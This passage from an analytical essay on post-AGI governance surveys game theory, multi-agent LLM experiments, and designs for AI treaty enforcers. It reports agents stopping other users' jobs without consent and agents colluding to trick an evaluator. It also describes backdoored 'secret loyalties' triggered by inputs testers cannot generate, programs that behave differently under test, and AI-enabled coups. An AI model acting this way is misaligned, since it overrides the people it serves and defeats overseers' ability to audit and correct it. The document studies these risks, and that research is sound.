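A liberal state survives easily until someone can build the automated police state. After that, survival requires a strength of 7, and the strict state is the best remaining choice. Welfare falls from 8 to 5 even in countries that never become automated police states. AGI might cause such a change by letting governments replace the workers, taxpayers and soldiers whose cooperation they now need.

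Selection could also reduce the number of states. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) models conflicts in which more powerful societies have an advantage. When outsiders have little influence, one society tends to become a hegemon. In a simple example, the hegemon also takes too much from its people, with high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. A world of many owners could therefore move towards a singleton without anyone planning it.

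Competition does not always favour institutions that harm people. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other forms of organisation partly because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures. This made them better at war but also helped traders. Political scientists dispute how far foreign rivals drove the centralisation of states. Cheaper transport and communication made direct rule easier, and rulers wanted more revenue whether or not a neighbour threatened them.

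After hearing MacInnes present the argument in 2025, Schaeffer could not decide whether it was a set of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its steps are hard to deny, but they don't show how strong the pressure is. If the pressure is weak, rich countries could keep generous institutions for centuries.

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes Liam Patell's talk at the same workshop, "Evolutionary Game Theory and the Structure of States", as a direct rebuttal. Patell found that two states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare, so competition need not erode it. This may be easier for two states than for many, because each can respond to the other. A government that reduced its citizens' welfare to gain an edge would lose that edge as soon as its only rival did the same, so both might hold back. If there were twenty states, two that held back could still lose to any of the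 other eighteen.

### AI agents with nobody in charge

If many owners delegate their decisions to AI agents, the order's stability will depend partly on how the agents treat one another. Early experiments found that AI agents could be poor at sustaining cooperation. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, much like a player using the grim trigger strategy. In the 2024 GovSim experiments, groups of language models managed shared resources such as a fishery. Most groups exhausted the resources, and even the best model sustained them in fewer than 54% of runs.

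Newer models still have trouble when each serves a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everyone (a "coordinator") with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. In another, programmers' agents competed to get corrections into a software release before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models when agents on a team could message each other. The first two settings are scored against the best possible result, and the clinic by the share of urgent cases handled successfully.

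| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and made bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

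Larger teams often did less. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. This resembles a state leaving punishment to others, although these agents had nobody to punish.

Some agents interfered with their neighbours instead. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Overriding neighbours can therefore improve the total result, which would make it harder for owners to agree that the agent had done anything wrong.

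Measures other than a coordinator also worked. When every agent in the clinic received clear rules, such as not sending urgent patients elsewhere, the Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of cases and the Sonnet 5 teams in 92%, better than with either coordinator. In the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priorities did about as well without a leader as with one. For group orders, the most useful change was locking the checkout until the agent had read its messages.

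These results give some support to an order with many owners, since separate agents did very well once they followed the same rules. But Paliskara and colleagues wrote the rules and controlled the platform, and they warn that shared systems that arise on their own may lack a leader or good guidance. Also, none of the agents was trying to gain lasting power over the others.

Agents can also fail because they are too similar. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When a one-sentence warning told them that others might follow a routing tip, most took the same road, leaving the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other families of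 models shifted in the same direction without getting stuck. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

If all twenty states used the same model to interpret intelligence reports, that would undermine the assumption that their errors are independent. One misleading signal could convince every state at once that a rival was about to attack, so having twenty owners would provide little more protection against a mistake than having one.

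A small difference between agents may be enough to make them choose different options. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they split up well between the available options. Groups using the model Sol averaged 6.0 jobs with no extra information, 5.1 when every agent saw the same number, and 7.3 when each saw a different one. Groups using a Gemini model also did best with different numbers. The numbers did not help groups using Haiku, where all the agents made the same choice in every condition.

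## Enforcement by a single AI system or a jointly controlled one

If all twenty states relied on the same AI model, they would share its errors without gaining a common enforcer. They could instead build one, an AI system strong enough to stop a forbidden project on its own. No state would then have to volunteer for the danger of punishing a defector, and no coalition would have to form before the defector became too powerful for it to stop. But all twenty would depend on the enforcer continuing to do its task, and on whoever could change its instructions.

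### Three possible enforcers

Tegmark's gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. In Conn's summary, people live alongside helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some merge with machines, but the gatekeeper holds back technological progress forever. The gatekeeper's task is much narrower than that of Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs society under strict rules most people welcome. The twenty states would have to break their own ban once to build a gatekeeper, and whoever wrote its goal would briefly hold the advantage the ban is meant to deny everyone.

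A less capable enforcer might be enough. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that governments with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. Roughly human-level AI would suffice if there were enough of it. This could solve the commitment problem that keeps others from trusting a rising state's promises, because the state could not break the compromise even after it grew strong.

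The third design, which Tegmark calls "1984", is a surveillance state in which human officials ban certain kinds of AI research and watch for violations. It doesn't require anyone to trust a machine, but the officials could use their powers against anyone they disliked.

| | Gatekeeper | Treaty enforcer run by AI | Human surveillance state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could misuse it** | Whoever writes its goal | Whoever controls its software | Its officials and their leader |
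| **Who could refuse a bad order** | Perhaps nobody | States with a veto | Its human staff |
| **Equality beneath it** | Among people, but not with the machine | Among states, if they share control | Unlikely, since officials have power over everyone else |

Either AI enforcer could make punishment more credible. The nineteen states might forgive an offender because they wanted to trade with it again, but an AI designed to carry out a penalty would have no such reason. An enforcer 100 times as strong as one state would also have almost 20 months before the fast-growing defector matched it. Making the enforcer ten times stronger would add only another ten months, so it would still have to find the defector's project early.

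### Whether equals could live under an enforcer

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution might need to control only military power, unauthorised travel into space and possibly the spread of some ideas. The space rule matters because anyone who escaped could build a rival civilisation. An enforcer limited to these matters could leave property, work and local government alone. An egalitarian society could vote on the enforcer's rules, because an enforcer that is too strong to overthrow can still obey election results.

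Surveillance is harder to reconcile with equality. The most thorough version in *AGI and Lock-in* assigns one AI to watch each person, though Finnveden and colleagues consider this far more than an institution would need. They note that in 2022, renting eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the faster rate, the annual cost would be $2.3 trillion, a small percentage of world output.

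People watched equally by machines could still be equal to one another, as long as nobody had special access to the recordings. A human surveillance state cannot easily meet that condition, because its officials would know things about other citizens that those citizens could not know about them, and a leader could use this to blackmail opponents. Giving the recordings to a treaty enforcer would help only if its operators could not search them for other purposes.

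### How an institution could last for millions of years

Governments have usually failed to make their rules permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes changed because leaders died, because new technology favoured different values, or because soldiers joined a rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove each of these causes.

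The argument starts with how to preserve values. A written constitution cannot answer questions its authors never imagined, but an AI judge could discuss difficult cases with the founders for years. The institution would store this judge and restart it in its original state whenever a new dispute arose. A treaty that banned "dangerous AI" could therefore apply to inventions unknown when the states signed it.

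Digital copying would protect the judge from decay. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of corrupting any one copy of a piece of data, and the institution uses the version found in most copies. If the accidents are independent, the chance of error falls to about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the data from earthquakes and local wars.

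The institution would then need staff who shared its goals. AI workers could run its power stations, weapons and offices, so human soldiers could not bring it down by refusing orders. But the AI workers' goals might drift as they learned about a changing world. To limit this, the institution could regularly return workers to an earlier tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote. If each of eleven voters had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong about six times in a million.

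Finally, the institution would need enough force to protect itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then produce far more loyal AI workers than it had possible opponents, and monitor anyone who might threaten it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

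They are most confident about preserving information and keeping outsiders from disrupting a dominant institution. They are less sure that people could build reliably loyal AI, or that its goals would never drift. Stability seems easier to them over millions of years than over trillions, because an institution on Earth could avoid drift by letting society stagnate. Over longer periods it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself.

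### What could break it

The calculation for the eleven judges assumes that their mistakes are independent. If there were a 1% chance that a single argument would mislead all of them, adding more judges would not reduce that chance. An institution might therefore refuse to let its judges hear certain arguments. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the institution stops all philosophy that could change its values, or even all technological progress. Such an institution might survive because it could no longer discover any mistakes its founders had made.

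A central enforcer is also more vulnerable to hacking, because a single hack might disable or capture it everywhere at once, whereas in a world of many independent powers the damage would be local. The enforcer also has to understand the systems it polices. A human-level AI might not recognise what a much more capable system was doing, so the enforcer would have to keep up with the best technology or prevent anyone from building something better. The order therefore still depends on finding a forbidden project before it succeeds.

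Building loyal AI may be harder at the start than the argument implies. Once an institution dominates, it can ban rival systems and spend years testing its own. But a state rushing to create the first enforcer might lose to a less careful rival if it stopped for those tests. Twenty states that had already agreed to halt development would be better able to take the time, provided none of them was cheating.

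### When players can read each other's programs

Before handing weapons to a joint enforcer, each state would want proof that the others had made the same commitment. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit computer programs that can read one another. Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.

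Two copies recognise each other and cooperate, so each state gets 3. If one state replaces its copy with any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the state that switched gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even without a later round in which to retaliate. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, since a state facing a program that always defects can do no better than to run one too.

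Because each program responds to the other's rule before either state moves, the threat against a bid for permanent dominance no longer depends on the victims surviving to punish the winner. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains that Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these one-round games, under which every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. Many bad agreements could therefore be stable too, as in repeated games.

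The simplest program is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy would make both defect. So would writing the same rule in two programming languages. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already proposed fixing this for idealised programs by making cooperation depend on what the other program does instead of on its exact wording.

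Critch extended this approach to programs with limited computing resources. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots can cooperate with each other, although they seem certain to defect because each needs proof that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this puzzle without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

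Two FairBots cooperate with each other as long as they can search far enough for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, a logical system that can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true" can also prove *p*. Here *p* is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Their code shows that if a short enough proof of *p* exists, both will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length therefore guarantees that they find the proof. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects too.

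Real programs are much harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. The top three programs ignored this code and played randomly. Glass instead had players describe their strategies in ordinary language and asked a language model to apply them. Each player in turn saw the other player's strategy, then either split a sum equally or kept it all. Among nine strategies, the one that shared only with players who would share back scored highest, and the one that always kept everything scored lowest.

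Strategies meant to discourage exploitation can end up punishing each other. This happened in Glass's tournament between one strategy that refused to share with players who were generous to exploiters and another that refused to share with anyone who would take advantage of an unconditional sharer. Twenty states could face the same problem if some programs punished governments for trading with an offender and others punished anyone who cut off an innocent trading partner.

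AI systems are making such programs easier to write. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted programs that read their opponents' code and adapted to it. But a readable program is useful only if it controls the state's data centres and weapons. A government could publish a cooperative program and build a superintelligence in a laboratory not connected to it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what their rival sees, and neither randomises, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. A set of test questions offers little protection if a program can tell a test from the real situation and behave differently.

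More openness increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Openness would help the twenty states trust one another, but it could be dangerous inside the enforcer. If the enforcer contained several AI systems that were supposed to report each other's misconduct, being able to read one another's programs might help them agree to hide it.

### A superintelligence that turns against its maker

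Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a superintelligence built in violation of a ban should itself enforce the ban. States and companies would publicly agree that future AI systems should refuse to reward anyone who breaks the ban to build them, or should punish the offender. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human ideas of fairness would learn of the agreement, probably from its training data, and act on it. The defector would then receive no reward even if human inspectors never detected the violation.

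The earlier deterrence formula shows how much this could help. With a prize of 10 and the mild punishment, the other states have to stop 92% of attempts. If the offender thinks there is a 50% chance that its own AI will punish it just as severely, the requirement falls to 84%, and if it thinks the chance is 90%, the requirement falls to 18%. Above about 92%, an attempt is not worthwhile even if the other states would never stop one.

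One objection is that a defector could build an AI loyal only to its owner. Manheim grants this but argues that an AI with no respect for commitments or widely shared norms would be disastrous for its owner too. This reply is weak unless such an AI is also likely to betray its owner. An AI that ignores treaties might still obey a ruler reliably, and the ruler might want it for that reason.

The argument for long-lasting institutions strengthens the objection. Finnveden and colleagues think people could eventually build AI that faithfully serves almost any goal, including obeying one dictator. If they are right, Manheim's threat would work mainly before developers had that much control, when a defector could not be sure of removing its AI's wider sense of fairness. But the defector would also run a greater risk of losing control altogether at that stage. The agreement would need broad public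 support but no new means of enforcement, and Manheim expects it to shift incentives at least slightly.

### Capturing the enforcer from inside

A defector who takes over the enforcer does not have to build a superintelligence or outgrow nineteen states. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group could seize power with AI. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that pass security tests. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use the resulting advantage in weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

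Many coups have failed because soldiers refused to take part. An enforcer with a fully loyal AI workforce would lack this protection. If someone captured it, the features that made it hard to overthrow would protect them, possibly forever. A human surveillance state is less efficient, but its staff can leak documents or disobey, so a coup there may be easier to reverse.

Splitting control makes capture harder. Suppose the enforcer has five controllers. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to help a coup and, separately, a 10% chance of refusing a justified order, perhaps through fear or because of a dispute over the evidence. If their choices are independent, the number of approvals required has these effects:

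| Approvals required | Chance that a coup gets enough support | Chance that a justified order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five controllers to approve enforcement gives the best protection against a coup, but it lets any one of them stop the enforcer from acting. If the defector is one of the five, it will always refuse to authorise its own punishment, so enforcement fails every time. If three approvals are enough, the other four controllers fail to provide them only about 5% of the time.

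The approval rule could therefore depend on the decision. Three of the five controllers might be enough to shut down an unexplained data centre for a few days, whereas changing the enforcer's goals might require all five. In an emergency, the enforcer could act at once under rules the states had approved in advance, and any three controllers could stop it afterwards. Secure chips could similarly give several states a say over large training runs. None of these arrangements helps if someone has secretly changed the software that carries out the controllers' orders.

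Audits are meant to find such changes. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the most advanced systems, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Rival states have a strong reason to audit thoroughly, because a loyalty hidden by one would threaten the others. Auditors would need access to the training process as well as the finished system, which would reveal some of the secrets that make inspections controversial.

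Tests may still miss a carefully hidden loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues consider an AI that misbehaves only when it receives something its testers cannot generate, such as the factors of an enormous number. The person who chose the number would know the factors and could use them to trigger the misbehavior. Tools that reveal an AI's internal reasoning might expose the plan, but it is uncertain how well they will work on future systems.

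Using several suppliers also helps only if their systems do not cooperate against the people overseeing them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports about incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others. An enforcer made of several AI systems could therefore be less divided than its designers intended.

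### An enforcer with the wrong goal

Even if nobody captures the gatekeeper, its designers might give it a goal that they do not fully understand. A gatekeeper told to prevent superintelligence by any means might ban ordinary computers or imprison every computer scientist. If it were stronger than everyone else, nobody would be able to correct it, whereas an order among twenty states can survive one badly behaved AI if the others are strong enough to contain it.

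This danger comes mostly at the beginning, whereas the risk of defection in a treaty accumulates over time. In the earlier example, twenty states that stopped 92% of attempts had a 15% chance of being defeated within ten years and 56% within fifty. Suppose a single enforcer has a 5% chance of being misaligned from the start, and insiders have a 0.2% chance of capturing it each year. The combined risk is about 7% after ten years and 14% after fifty. If the chance of initial misalignment is 20%, the combined risk rises to 22% after ten years and 28% after fifty, so the enforcer is more dangerous than the treaty over ten years but safer over fifty.

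These figures treat every failure as equally bad. A misaligned gatekeeper might kill everyone, while a state that won a race might leave most people alive under its rule. If the states waited to build the enforcer, safety research could reduce the initial risk. But each year of waiting would also risk a defection, so the best time to build it would depend on how quickly the research progressed.

A successful enforcer might also preserve a mistaken rule. The twenty states might later learn how to build superintelligence safely and want its help in curing diseases, but the gatekeeper might still forbid it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making institutions stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Voters would need reliable information, since an enforcer that controlled what they could read might mislead them to keep its rules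 in place.

An expiry date would force the states to reconsider the rules, but it could bring back the problem of the known last round. If everyone knew that enforcement would end in 2060, a state could prepare its AI project and start it as soon as the enforcer shut down. Renewing enforcement well before the deadline would reduce this danger, as would keeping the old rules in force while the states negotiated new ones. But a state that benefited from the old rules could then gain by prolonging the negotiations.

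The founders could instead begin with an enforcer designed to last a few decades and make it more durable as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can increase its stability gradually, without settling all its values at the start. This would leave more chances to correct an early mistake, but also more chances for a faction to change the enforcer's goal to favour itself. Carlsmith worries that power over what people may create could become power to crush dissent, and this worry applies at every revision.

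The AI systems inside the enforcer may have interests. Repeatedly resetting a conscious AI, or putting copies of it through frightening tests of loyalty, could be a serious wrong. Finnveden and colleagues think people might be able to design AI that such treatment would not harm. If that is not possible, a society might achieve equality among its human citizens by relying on AI workers that it created to obey and never allowed to change their minds.
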